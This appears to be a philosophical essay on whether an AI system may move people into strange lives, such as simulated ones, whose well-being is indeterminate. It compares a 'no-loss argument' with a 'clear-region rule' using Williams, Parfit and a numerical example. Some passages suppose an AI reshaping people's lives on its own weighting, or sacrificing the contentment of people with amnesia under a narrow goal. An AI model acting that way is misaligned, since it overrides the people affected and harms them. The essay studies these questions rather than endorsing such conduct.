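# Whether AI May Push People Into Lives That No Fact Makes Better or Worse

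## How the idea of well-being can fail to rank a life

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else, and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Philosophers in these camps have argued mostly about ordinary human lives, and they seldom disagree about which of those lives go better. For example, it is clear without any theory that a healthy person with close friends has a better life than a lonely prisoner in constant pain.

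An advanced AI system might be able to offer people lives far outside that range, such as a life inside a simulation or one with rebuilt emotions. Some researchers already want human well-being to be a target for AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) compares an AI system to a physician, whose job is to promote health as well as prevent disease, and declines to choose one theory of flourishing over the others. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes measures of flourishing as the standard of success for AI, arguing that AI amplifies whatever objective people build into it. Both proposals depend on being able to tell, at least roughly, when a life has become better. People can tell this for most lives, but for some very strange lives there may be no fact about whether they are better or worse.

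### Where measures of happiness diverge

The blogger Scott Alexander described the problem informally in a 2018 essay, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He starts by noting that grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm is usually not the person with the strongest grip. Over most of the range, the word "strong" covers both, and it makes sense to call Mike Tyson stronger than an 80-year-old woman. But when we compare Tyson with another very strong man, we may only be able to say that Tyson has the stronger arm and the other man the stronger grip.

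Alexander thinks that happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries come out on top when pollsters ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin America when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and Africa when they ask how meaningful life is. He still thinks happiness is real, since a millionaire with a loving family is plainly happier than a prisoner with chronic pain. But a Finn might rate her life highly and feel little positive emotion, while a Costa Rican rates her life lower and feels a great deal. Which of them is happier depends on what "happier" means, and most people don't use the word precisely enough to settle it.

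His choice of countries is now dated. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin et al., 2026) still ranks Finland first for life evaluation, at 7.764 out of 10, but Costa Rica is now fourth, at 7.439, the highest place a Latin American country has ever reached. The pattern behind his example has held up better, since six of the top ten countries for positive emotion are Latin American and only one is in Western Europe. *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports that Sweden came second for life evaluation and nineteenth for meaning in a separate survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries.

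When measures of happiness disagree about who is happier, one of them might still be the right one, so the disagreement does not prove that there is no fact about who is happier. Helliwell and colleagues defend life evaluation as the best overall measure of how a life is going. VanderWeele replies that people asked to evaluate their lives often have money and status in mind, and that a single question misses much of what matters. More polling might not end this disagreement, because both sides accept that the rankings differ and dispute which should count.

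Alexander traces the problem to how people learn the word "happy." A child hears her father call the millionaire happy and her mother call the prisoner sad, and after enough such cases she can use the word herself. Life satisfaction and positive emotion went together in all her examples, so the examples could not teach her which of the two happiness is. Two children may therefore learn slightly different rules, which Alexander draws as a red line and a green line through the same cloud of points. By the red rule, Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4; by the green rule, Finland scores 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. If asked whether Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, "Mr. Red" and "Ms. Green" would immediately give the same answer. They might agree 99.9 percent of the time and never find out that they had different concepts. The word's extension, which is the set of things it applies to, is the same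 for both of them across every case either has met, but differs across new ones.

A line halfway between the two would be the natural candidate for the correct one if both ingredients of happiness came in known units and mattered equally, but Alexander knows of no way to establish either condition.

Alexander drops the comparison with grip and arm strength for the most extreme cases, because a man with the best grip in the world still has a fairly good arm. The best outcome under one moral theory can be terrible under another. Some utilitarians might be delighted by a universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria, but a religious believer would find it abominable. Alexander therefore uses the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area, with the lines standing for moral theories. Several lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but beyond West Oakland the Red Line goes to Richmond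 and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. People who learned their values from cases where the theories agree have no settled view about which theory they were following. Many were trying to follow all of them at once, which is why the same person can be repelled by the extreme outcomes of two opposing theories.

Alexander is discussing morality as a whole here, but the ingredients of a good life can separate in the same way. He admits that the argument troubles only people who, like him, think ethics depends on our own conception of it. Someone who believes that what is good for people is a fact independent of how anyone learned the word "good" can reply that the strange cases also have right answers, however hard they are to discover.

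### Old words and new cases

Philosophers of language call part of this problem "open texture", a term Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, take his central idea to be that most everyday concepts have limits in some directions but not in others. On the working definition in Shapiro's *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (2025), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. His example, borrowed from a dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". Now that one woman can supply the egg, a second carry the child and a third bring it up, it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother, because speakers formed the word when one woman normally did all three. "Death" became unclear in a similar way when surgeons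 learned to stop a heart and restart it, as Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Extrapolation*.

A mathematical case in Shapiro's paper is even closer to well-being. It concerns two principles for comparing the sizes of collections. A whole is larger than any of its parts, and two collections are the same size when their members pair off one to one. The principles never conflict for finite collections, but they do for infinite ones. The even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, yet the two collections pair off exactly. Mathematicians now keep the pairing principle and drop the other, but Paolo Mancosu has shown that a consistent, if clumsier, theory can do the reverse. Shapiro distinguishes this case, in which past usage gives conflicting guidance, from open texture proper, in which it gives none. A life with unheard-of pleasure and almost no real relationships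 seems to pose the same problem of conflicting guidance. We know how to judge the pleasure and the isolation separately, but we have no rule for combining the two judgments.

An old complaint is that far-fetched examples cannot teach us anything. W. V. Quine made it about personal identity, arguing that when we ask what sameness of person requires in unprecedented circumstances, we assume that words have a logical force beyond the needs that shaped them. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, answers that such cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. That is a fair defence of using imagined cases, but it does less to show that the cases have answers. The child in Alexander's story will also have an opinion about the Finn and the Costa Rican, which Alexander attributes to chance differences in how she learned the word.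 Parfit himself later argues that some of the strong beliefs are false.

### Alpha's perfect life

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes Alpha, who can step into a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life. An observer may know exactly what will happen to her there and still not know whether it would be good for her. Her pleasure would come from social relations with simulated people, and the observer does not know how much it matters that they are not real. Learning more about the machine or Alpha's experiences would not help.

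Williams uses the case to illustrate uncertainty about values, in which some view of what is good is correct but the observer does not know which. He does not say that there is no fact about how Alpha's simulated life ranks, but he does make this kind of claim about a choice between charities. Someone with a bag of goods to give away must choose between a charity for the homeless and a charity for the arts, and may know exactly how much good the gift would do at each. Following the philosopher John Broome, Williams holds that there is no fact about how much extra artistic activity among poor children is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. If there is likewise no fact about how much pleasure makes up for the loss of real company, then there is no fact about how Alpha's life ranks either.

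Three situations are easy to confuse, and only the first is "indeterminate". There is *no fact* about whether Alpha would be better off when neither the details of her two possible lives nor what we mean by well-being settles the question. There is *a fact nobody knows* when one answer is correct but people can't find it. Her two lives are *equally good* when they in fact tie.

Not everyone accepts this kind of indeterminacy. Timothy Williamson holds that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which we cannot locate because they shift with tiny changes in how people talk. If he is right, Alpha's prospects are determinate but unknown. Ruth Chang denies that hard comparisons between different goods are indeterminate. Williams finds Williamson's position strange on its face, since a person who knows that no fact exists has nothing to wonder about and no evidence to gather, but he treats it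 as a serious rival.

### An illustration in numbers

A small example makes the structure easier to see. The numbers are invented, and nobody claims to be able to measure a life this way. Score each life from 0 to 100 on happiness, and again on agency-and-attachment, meaning how far the person directs her own life and has real ties to other people. Her well-being is a weighted average of the two:

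well-being = *w* × happiness + (1 − *w*) × agency-and-attachment

An *admissible weighting* is a way of weighing the goods in a life against each other that fits everything we clearly mean by well-being. Suppose our firm judgements about ordinary lives rule out any *w* below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the meaning of "well-being" gives no reason to prefer any one of the remaining values.

| Life | Happiness | Agency-and-attachment | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
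|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present life | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary improvement | 60 | 58 | 58.8 | 59 | 59.2 |
| Unprecedented life | 100 | 10 | 46 | 55 | 64 |

One life is *determinately better* than another if it scores higher on every admissible weighting, and *determinately worse* if it scores lower on every one. The ordinary improvement is determinately better than the present life, by at least 8.8 points. The unprecedented life scores 4 points lower than the present life at one end of the range of weights and 14 points higher at the other, and the two score the same at a weight of about 0.44. Compared with the ordinary improvement, it scores between 12.8 points lower and 4.8 points higher, and the two score the same at about 0.55. The unprecedented life is therefore neither determinately better nor determinately worse than either of the others.

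The range of scores widens as the gap between a life's two components grows. Moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 shifts the score by a fifth of that gap, which is 0.4 points for the ordinary improvement and 18 for the unprecedented life. A life at (100, 100) would score 100 on every weighting, however odd it looked from outside. The unprecedented life is still determinately better than a life at (40, 40) and determinately worse than one at (70, 70), and the ranking fails only for lives in between.

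The *clear region* is the range of lives whose well-being can be compared with that of ordinary lives without indeterminacy. An *unprecedented life* is one so unlike any that people have lived that its comparison with ordinary lives is indeterminate. The line between them must allow for small indeterminacies, because near-ties also occur among ordinary lives. A life at (52, 48) scores between 49.6 and 50.4, so there is also no fact about whether it is better or worse than the present life, but the difference is less than half a point either way. A person who chose the unprecedented life might lose a little or gain a great deal, and on the example's assumptions there is no fact about which.

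### The question and three answers

Suppose that an AI system can move people from the present life into the unprecedented one, and that it is not mistaken about what either life contains. Should it? According to the *no-loss argument*, if no fact makes the new life worse, nothing is lost by moving people into it. Under the opposing *clear-region rule*, an AI should bring about only lives inside the clear region. This rule still allows some changes, such as the move from (50, 50) to (60, 58). People who reject both positions hold that where no fact ranks two lives, an AI should not choose either one for people, and only the person who would live the life may decide.

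## The case that nothing is lost where no fact makes a life worse

When someone complains that a change has harmed a person, we expect them to say how that person is now worse off. If nobody can truthfully say so, the complaint seems to fail. The no-loss argument applies this everyday thought to unprecedented lives:

1. Moving a person into a new life causes a loss only if the new life is worse for that person than the old one.
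2. No fact makes the unprecedented life worse than the present one.
3. So moving a person into the unprecedented life causes no loss.
4. A change that causes no loss needs no special justification.
5. So an AI needs no special justification for moving people into the unprecedented life.

A "special justification" is a reason beyond those people have for doing anything. For example, we demand evidence of benefit from a surgeon before an operation. The argument concerns only well-being, not consent or effects on other people.

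Of this argument's premises, the claim that no fact ranks the two lives has the most support among philosophers. Broome and Williams make a claim of this kind about the two charities, and Parfit suggested that some questions about value may have no answer. None of them concludes that an AI may therefore move people into strange lives. The other premises come from common sense, which holds, for example, that someone who swaps a ten-pound note for two fives has lost nothing and owes nobody an explanation.

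*Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy* (Mandik, 2015) makes a related argument about mind uploading, in which a machine scans and destroys a brain and a computer then runs a copy of the mind. Mandik finds the arguments that a person would survive this and the arguments that she would not equally compelling, and he is drawn to the view that neither side can win. He then argues that we can assess the value of believing in survival without knowing whether the belief is true, because believers may outlast everyone else. In a story by Greg Egan that he retells, biological humans refuse uploading because they don't regard it as survival, and a wave of radiation then kills them all, leaving no one to dispute the uploaded minds' view.

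Mandik is writing about survival, not well-being, and he does not claim that an uploaded person loses nothing. He calls the choice to upload "daring", and defines a daring person as someone who risks an avoidable harm for the sake of a gain, without knowing which will come. By that definition, the choice is daring only if the person could lose something.

### Parfit on questions with no answer

In a passage of *On What Matters* that Williams quotes, Parfit suggests that some normative questions, which are questions about what is good or what people ought to do, might have no answer. He compares them to the question "Is he bald?" A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but Parfit thinks that for some men in between, it is neither true that they are bald nor true that they are not bald, so the question has no answer.

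The question "Is the unprecedented life worse than the present one?" could be of this kind. If so, there is a good reply to an anxious relative who asks, "But what if it turns out to be worse?" On Parfit's account, there is no hidden fact that could turn out to be bad news. Williams adds that people who accept this account should not treat the matter as a gamble, because they should have no confidence in a claim that is not true, whereas a gambler has some confidence in each outcome.

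But Parfit's account also causes trouble for the argument. By his reasoning, it is not true that the unprecedented life is worse, but it is also not true that it is *not* worse. The claim that nothing is lost means that the life is not worse, so it is no truer than the claim that something is lost. The argument moves from "it is not true that the life is worse" to "the life is not worse", but anyone who believes that some questions have no answer has to distinguish the two claims.

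A defender could repair the step by redefining loss, so that a change causes a loss only if it is *true* that the new life is worse. Then, if no such truth exists, there is no loss. Williams's example about a bird shows how this kind of rule works.

### The bower bird

Bower birds love blue things, and Williams imagines one for which the value of an outcome is the number of blue objects in it. At present there are *N* blue objects and no borderline ones. If the bird pecks to the right, it creates one more blue object, and the value rises to *N* + 1. If it pecks to the left, it creates two greenish-blue objects that are borderline cases of blue. If it does nothing, the value stays at *N*.

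Pecking left is the best choice if the two new objects are blue, since the value is then *N* + 2. If they are not blue, the value is still *N* and the bird has wasted its effort by pecking left. Because there is no fact about whether they are blue, there seems to be no fact about which way the bird should peck.

Williams points out that this depends on whether the bird's rule is "count the things that are blue" or "count the things of which it is true that they are blue." In standard logic the two rules always give the same number, because an object is blue exactly when it is true that it is blue. Someone who agrees with Parfit has to give up that equivalence. It is not true that a borderline object is blue, and it is also not true that it is not blue. The equivalence would then imply that the object is both not blue and not not blue, which is a contradiction. Without the equivalence, the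 two rules can give different counts, and a bird that counts only the things of which it is true that they are blue will ignore the borderline objects.

Some other philosophers hold that borderline claims are both true and false. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, in which case each borderline object counts to the degree that the claim "this is blue" is true of it.

| Status of "this object is blue" | What the two objects add | Which way the bird should peck |
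|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | Right |
| Both true and false | 2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | Right |

The bird gets a definite instruction in every row, even though the colour of the objects remains indeterminate. This makes the method attractive to a defender of the no-loss argument, who wants to conclude that there is definitely no loss when the comparison is indeterminate.

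For the bird, doing nothing is like staying in the present life in the numerical example, pecking right is like the ordinary improvement, and pecking left is like moving to the unprecedented life. Suppose that a change in well-being counts only when it is true that the life gets better or true that it gets worse. Moving from the present life to the unprecedented one then counts as neither a loss nor a gain, because it is not true that the unprecedented life is worse or that it is better.

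This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the argument to justify action. An AI that tries to raise well-being would value the ordinary improvement at about nine points and the unprecedented life at zero, so it would choose the ordinary improvement, just as the bird pecks right. If no ordinary improvement were available, the AI would still have no reason to prefer the unprecedented life to the present one. Even a small cost, such as the electricity for a simulation, would be reason enough not to move anyone.

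If a defender ignored borderline losses but counted borderline gains, moving to the unprecedented life would be attractive, but so would moving back, because returning to the present life is an improvement on weightings below about 0.44. An AI that followed this rule would have a reason to move a person into the unprecedented life, then a reason to move her out, and so on without end.

The other treatments of borderline claims don't help the argument either. If such claims are both true and false, it is true that the unprecedented life is worse, so there is a loss. If truth comes in degrees, we need a way to assign them. One option Williams describes is to use the share of admissible ways of making a term precise that make the claim true. If we count all weightings between 0.4 and 0.6 equally, "the unprecedented life is worse than the present life" is true to degree 0.22 and "it is better"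 is true to degree 0.78. That might give an AI some reason to move people, but it also means that "nothing is lost" is not fully true. When the comparison is with the ordinary improvement, "the unprecedented life is better" is true only to degree 0.27. Counting all weightings equally is also an extra assumption.

### Where the comparison with the bird breaks down

Williams himself warns that the method does not extend very naturally to cases where we must weigh different values against each other, such as choosing between the arts charity and the homeless charity. Alpha's choice is such a case. The bird can go through its objects one at a time and leave out the borderline ones, but nothing about the unprecedented life in the numerical example is borderline in this way. Both of its component scores are exact, and only the rate of exchange between them is indeterminate.

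It is therefore unclear where the words "it is true that" belong. If we apply them to the comparison, the move causes no loss, because it is not true that the new life is worse. But we could also apply them to the score, and credit each life only with the points that it truly has. The unprecedented life then gets 46, the highest score it reaches on every admissible weighting, while the present life gets 50. The move then loses four points, although this version also follows the bird's rule of counting only what is true.

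There is also a more general objection to ignoring whatever is borderline. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, borrows a machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. It changes a man so much that there is no fact about whether the person who comes out is the man who went in. Before he enters, a broker offers him an investment in which he pays perhaps 100 dollars now and the person who comes out receives thousands. The man cares only about himself, and if he refuses, he will spend the money on a party.

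Williams first considers a different machine, which gives the man an even chance of surviving unchanged. Investing is worth 100 if he survives and −100 if he does not, while refusing is worth 10 if he survives and −90 if he does not. Investing averages 0 and refusing averages −40, so he should invest. The man cannot average the values this way for the Cabinet, because he already knows everything there is to know and so has no chances to weigh them by.

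Suppose he refuses every such offer, however large the prize. He then treats the person who comes out exactly as he would treat a stranger. A selfish man should care about that person's interests if and only if that person is himself, so by always ignoring them, he acts as though it were settled that he will not survive. But his survival was supposed to be indeterminate. If he always accepts, he makes the opposite mistake and acts as though it were settled that he will survive.

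A parallel argument applies to losses of well-being. Suppose we should guard against a change for the sake of a person's well-being exactly when it makes her worse off. Then an AI that never guards against borderline losses has in effect decided that they are not losses, even though there is supposed to be no fact about whether they are. Someone who follows Parfit can reply that we need to guard only against changes that *truly* make people worse off. This reply is consistent, but it assumes what the critic of the no-loss argument denies.

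### Acts that no neutral person can condemn

A defender might do better to drop the claim that nothing is lost and argue directly that the AI does nothing wrong. Williams offers a rule about permission that seems to support this. His main example is a voter who told Mary, while drinking at a party, that he would vote for her as party president. He remembers his exact words, but they were ambiguous, and he was drunk enough that there is no fact about whether he made a promise. He later learns that her rival, Fred, has much better policies. He ought to vote for Mary if he promised and for Fred if he didn't. Thinking more about what he said won't help him, and he still has to vote.

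Williams separates what the voter really ought to do, which is indeterminate, from the guidance someone in his position can use. For guidance, he proposes that a choice is permissible if and only if it is not determinately impermissible. The voter may therefore vote for either candidate. A stricter rule that allowed only determinately permissible choices would forbid both votes and leave him with advice he could not follow.

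The main argument for the rule is that nobody has grounds to blame the voter for his choice. Suppose he chooses Mary and somebody blames him for it. To blame him as a wrongdoer, the critic has to hold that voting for Mary was wrong, and so that there was no promise, but no fact settles whether there was one. A critic who stays neutral on that question has no grounds for blame, and one who takes a side is only reopening it with a judgement as groundless as the voter's.

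This works well for unprecedented lives. A critic who objects that an AI made Alpha worse off by moving her out of her present life must be relying on a weighting below about 0.44, and nothing in the meaning of "well-being" favours those weightings over the higher ones. The critic may have other complaints, for example that Alpha never agreed, but has no neutral basis for saying that the AI harmed her. I think that is the most the no-loss argument can establish, and it does not depend on any unusual view about truth.

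The permission is limited, though. In a companion paper, *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams (2016) calls it "weak" permission and keeps "strong" permission for acts that really are permissible. In his example, a gift to the arts charity does 20 units of good for the arts, and the same gift to the homeless charity does 25 units of good in relieving suffering. The weight on the arts can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remainder on relief. At 0.4, the arts gift scores 8 and the homeless gift 15. At 0.6, the scores are 12 and 10. There is no fact about which gift is better, so each is weakly permissible. A neutral audience would not condemn either gift but could not approve of either.

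The same numbers show why the comparison with swapping banknotes is misleading. If the arts gift gets one more point, the scores become 9 against 15 at one end and 13 against 10 at the other, so there is still no fact about which gift is better. In a true tie, a small bonus makes one option better. For example, if a donor has no reason to prefer one credit card to another and one card company offers to add 0.5 percent to the donation, the donor should use that card. Most of the appeal of "no loss, so no justification needed" comes from ties like this, but the choice between the present life and the unprecedented one is not a tie.

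Weak permission also commits the person who uses it. Someone who gives to the arts charity acts as though the weight on the arts were above about 0.56, and Williams holds that later choices of the same kind must be consistent with that weight. An AI that moved people into the unprecedented life would be acting on a weight for happiness above 0.44, and would have to keep to it in later cases. People who made the opposite judgement could still criticise the AI, though neutral people could not.

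Williams thinks such choices should leave a person uneasy. The voter who chooses Mary now judges that he did promise, and so that he voted rightly. Yet he knows he could just as easily have made the opposite judgement and voted wrongly by his current one. Williams compares him to an unreliable coffee machine, which can still make a great cup of coffee. The act may be fine, but the way the voter reached it is a defect in him, and a moral person avoids making decisions this way where possible. If Williams had promised to bring the bower bird something blue, he would bring a clearly blue spoon rather than a borderline blue fork.

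Whether an AI can avoid the decision depends on its duty. If its duty is only to make nobody worse off, it can leave people where they are or give them the ordinary improvement. Both choices determinately satisfy that duty, so the AI does not need to rely on weak permission. If its duty is to give people the best life available, leaving them in their present life is determinately wrong, because the ordinary improvement is better on every weighting. There is then no fact about whether the ordinary improvement or the unprecedented life is best, and Williams's rule permits both. The rule is most useful to defenders of the no-loss argument who also believe in a duty to maximise well-being, and they must argue for that duty separately.

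### Why permission does not give a reason to move

Even where Williams's rule applies, it permits an AI to move people but gives the AI no reason to do so. If the present life and the unprecedented life are the only options, the rule permits the AI either to move Alpha or to leave her alone. An AI that acts only when it has a reason would leave her alone.

Uncertainty might give an AI a reason to move people. If Williamson is right that even vague words have sharp boundaries, one weighting is correct and nobody knows which. An AI that spread its confidence evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 would expect the unprecedented life to score 55, five points more than the present life. But relying on this reason means giving up the no-loss argument, because there would then be a fact about whether the new life is worse, and a 22 percent chance that it is. The ordinary improvement would also still have a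 higher expected score, at 59.

Williams would reject this calculation if the uncertainty is about which values are correct. He thinks uncertainty about ordinary facts, such as what a button does, affects what a person ought to do, but uncertainty about values does not. On his view, the AI ought to follow the correct weighting even if it cannot know what that is.

A reason for the move could also come from outside well-being. If Alpha simply wants to go, the AI would have a reason to help her, and Williams's rule would help it answer the charge that it had harmed her. But the case for moving would then rest on her wish, so this use of the argument is much more modest than its conclusion suggests.

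### Is there a general rule for indeterminate cases?

Used in this way, the premise that a change without loss needs no special justification becomes a general rule that people may do as they like where no fact decides. Williams cast doubt on such rules in 2012, when he argued that indeterminacy is "normatively silent". *Normative Rules for Indeterminacy* (Paganini 2018) summarises his view as the claim that no general rule governs what anyone, even God, should believe about indeterminate matters. Williams wanted to explain why indeterminacy provokes such different reactions. People can shrug at a colour patch on the border between red and orange, but few would shrug at a machine if it were indeterminate whether they would survive it.

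Normative silence is a claim about belief. If something similar holds for action, the mere fact that a comparison is indeterminate neither permits an AI to go ahead nor gives it a reason to hold back. That would undermine both the no-loss argument and any argument for the clear-region rule that relies on indeterminacy alone. Each side would have to explain what about well-being in particular supports its answer.

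Matti Eklund replied in 2013 that the view can be read in two ways. It may be the familiar idea, which Williams rejects, that "indeterminacy" is an umbrella term for several phenomena. Or it may be as radical as it sounds, in which case Williams's arguments do not adequately support it. The familiar idea would leave some room for the no-loss argument, since a rule could hold for one kind of indeterminacy and not for the others. A defender would then have to show that comparisons between lives belong to a kind for which "do as you like" is the right rule. Paganini rejects normative silence on different grounds, arguing that human rationality and philosophical inquiry need general rules about what to believe in indeterminate cases.

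Many theories imply that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that the claim is determinate. If this principle is true, the no-loss argument fails, because nobody could be certain that nothing is lost while also holding that it is indeterminate whether the new life is worse. But *Indeterminacy and Triviality* (Santorio and Williams 2022) shows that the principle has a very implausible consequence when combined with a few minimal assumptions, so critics of the no-loss argument cannot rely on the principle as a quick refutation.

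Without an agreed general rule, we have to look at how people should respond when the stakes are high. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, whom Williams quotes with approval, thinks that someone torn over an important choice should still be anxious after learning that there is no fact about what she should do. A defender of the no-loss argument has to explain why Alpha's anxiety should go away.

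## The case for keeping to lives we can clearly judge

Alpha could avoid her anxiety by choosing a life that she can compare with the one she has. The clear-region rule requires the AI to make that kind of choice. It first discards every life outside the clear region, then chooses among the rest as usual. In the numerical example, an AI that aims at well-being therefore discards the unprecedented life and gives the person the ordinary improvement.

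An AI told to keep things as they are would leave the same person at 50. The clear-region rule would let an AI cure diseases, and would also allow a simulated life at (100, 100), because no admissible weighting ranks that life below an ordinary one. The clear region may also grow. A commenter on Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* thought that people should avoid territory where every answer is repugnant, while slowly expanding the territory where moral judgement works.

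The rule forbids even some changes that are determinately better for the person who undergoes them. For someone at (40, 40), the unprecedented life is better on every weighting, by at least six points, but the rule still forbids the move because it depends on how a life compares with ordinary lives in general. A defender could relax the rule to allow all such changes, and some of the arguments below support only this relaxed version.

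### From risk to indeterminacy

If it would be wrong to cause some outcome, it is plausibly also wrong to risk causing it. Williams calls this idea moral safety and mentions in a note that someone might try to extend it to indeterminacy. On the extended principle, if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to bring about a situation that is not *determinately* free of it. Suppose it would be wrong to make Alpha worse off. The unprecedented life scores below her present life on some admissible weightings, so moving her into it would not determinately avoid making her worse off. The AI therefore should not move her.

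Williams points to the debate on vagueness and abortion for discussion of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, drawing on the philosopher Roy Sorensen, gives the question of when a fertilised egg becomes a person as an example of an absolute borderline case. No method could settle such a case, whereas in most borderline cases another method might succeed where one fails. If killing a person is wrong, the extended principle implies that killing a borderline person is wrong too. Someone who rejects that conclusion about abortion cannot simply assume the principle when discussing Alpha.

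The step from risk to indeterminacy also needs a defence. A risk is bad because the bad outcome may happen. *Abortion and moral risk* describes the argument from moral risk as a call to take seriously the possibility that our moral beliefs are mistaken, but where there is no fact, there is nothing to be mistaken about. A defender of the clear-region rule can answer that the principle rests on Alpha's entitlement to demand that the AI not make her worse off. The AI meets that demand only if her new life is not worse, and where no fact ranks the two lives, the claim that it is not worse is no truer than its opposite.

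A harder problem is that the principle can rule out every option. Suppose it is also wrong to deny someone a better life. If the only choices are the present life and the unprecedented one, leaving Alpha where she is isn't determinately free of that wrong, so the AI is not permitted to move her or to leave her. Adding the ordinary improvement as a third option doesn't help if the AI has a duty to provide the best life available, because the improvement isn't determinately the best.

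One reply is that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to benefit them. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel rejects this defence of environmental precaution, because a government that restricts a chemical is also acting and may do harm. The defence works better for an AI that leaves Alpha alone, since the AI merely fails to help her. It would not work for a government that banned such lives.

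Even then, the principle forbids too much. A move from (50, 50) to (52, 48) might leave a person 0.4 points worse off, so it isn't determinately harmless. Neither is much everyday help, such as finding someone a more enjoyable job further from her friends. A sensible version of the principle has to take account of how much worse the new life might be.

### The blue spoon and the greenish fork

Williams's preference for the blue spoon over the greenish-blue fork supports a milder conclusion. He would determinately keep his promise to the bower bird by bringing the spoon, but it is indeterminate whether he would keep it by bringing the fork.

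The case is awkward for people who agree with Parfit that borderline claims are neither true nor false. If they forbid an act only when it is true that the act is impermissible, they must permit both the spoon and the fork, and it is unclear how they can explain why the spoon is the better choice. Williams also permits both, but he can explain why the spoon is better. Someone could bring the fork in good conscience only by deciding arbitrarily that it counts as blue, so bringing the spoon is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

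An AI that has promised to leave nobody worse off is in the same position. A good AI would therefore choose the ordinary improvement, which determinately keeps the promise, even though Williams's rule about permission would not condemn moving someone to the unprecedented life.

An AI that makes several arbitrary judgements can also leave someone definitely worse off. Suppose a person already has the ordinary improvement. Using a weight of 0.6, an AI moves her to the unprecedented life, which scores 64 against 59.2. Later, using a weight of 0.4, it moves her back to the life she had before the ordinary improvement, which scores 50 against 46. Each move is an improvement on an admissible weighting, but she ends up at least 8.8 points worse off on *every* weighting. Williams prevents such sequences by requiring people to stick to their first judgement. An AI that never leaves the clear region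 doesn't have to make that judgement.

But Williams treats unreliability as a fault in the agent, not in the act, and Alpha may not care about the AI's character. If her life turns out well by her own lights, it is unclear why it should matter that the AI could easily have judged otherwise. One answer is that engineers design a way of deciding and then use it on many people. A person who makes an arbitrary call about one promise affects one bird, but an AI that settles on a weight above 0.44, and keeps to it as Williams requires, makes the same arbitrary call for everyone it moves.

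The fork also has no advantage over the spoon, whereas the unprecedented life might be 4.8 points better than the ordinary improvement. The case shows what an agent should do when it has a fixed standard to meet and a sure way of meeting it, but not that the agent should give up a possible gain for reliability when its task is to do as well as it can.

Williams's mirror case limits the argument further. Here he must choose between the greenish-blue fork and a plainly red knife, and he should bring the fork, because the knife would certainly break the promise. Similarly, an illness might be about to reduce a patient from (50, 50) to (30, 30) unless an AI moves her into the unprecedented life. The illness would certainly leave her worse off than she is now, while the move might not. By Williams's reasoning, the AI should move her, but the clear-region rule, taken strictly, forbids it. Reliability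 is therefore a reason to stay inside the region only when the region contains an acceptable option.

### People whom the definition leaves out

People with anterograde amnesia cannot form lasting new memories. They may smile, enjoy a meal and say that they are happy, but they lack the continuity of experience that normally accompanies happiness. If we used "happiness" only to describe people, psychologists could call this a separate kind of happiness without harming anyone. But an AI tasked with making people happy uses the word to decide whose condition matters. If it concludes that people with amnesia lack "true happiness", its goal no longer includes their contentment, and it may freely sacrifice that contentment for something else.

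The same could happen to someone whom an AI had moved into a very strange life. A person with an ordinary life can point to a clear loss when people mistreat her, but someone whose life may fall outside the concept of well-being can't count on being able to do so. An AI or a government could later settle on a definition that excluded her, and no fact would show that it had made a mistake. The clear-region rule protects people from this by keeping AIs from moving them into such lives.

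The numerical example doesn't support this argument. Taking 20 points of happiness from someone in the unprecedented life, with nothing in return, makes her worse off on every weighting, by 8 to 12 points. If she gets 15 points of agency-and-attachment in exchange, the result ranges from a gain of one point to a loss of six, but the range is the same for someone who starts at (50, 50). People in the unprecedented life therefore have as much protection as anyone else. Unsettled weights don't create the danger, which arises only when it is unclear whether the concept of well-being applies to a life at all.

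A critic will also say that the problem is the AI's goal, and that we should tell the AI to protect people with amnesia, not try to prevent unusual lives. Drawing a line around the lives we can clearly judge might even encourage neglect of people who already live beyond it. The clear-region rule need not have that effect, because it restricts the lives an AI may bring about and still fully protects everyone already alive. But if engineers could guarantee that protection, they could extend it to people who later moved into strange lives. The argument for the rule is therefore only as strong as our reasons for doubting such guarantees. It is a practical reason for caution while engineers cannot be sure what goals they have given an AI.

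### Choosing by the lowest score

Another commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a way to compare a small possible loss with a large one, which these arguments lack. The AI would collect all the value functions that roughly agree about familiar situations, rescale them to match in those situations, and choose the option whose lowest score under any of them is highest. In the numerical example, the lowest scores are 46 for the unprecedented life, 50 for the present life and 58.8 for the ordinary improvement. By this method, the AI should make the ordinary improvement or, if it can't, leave people where they are.

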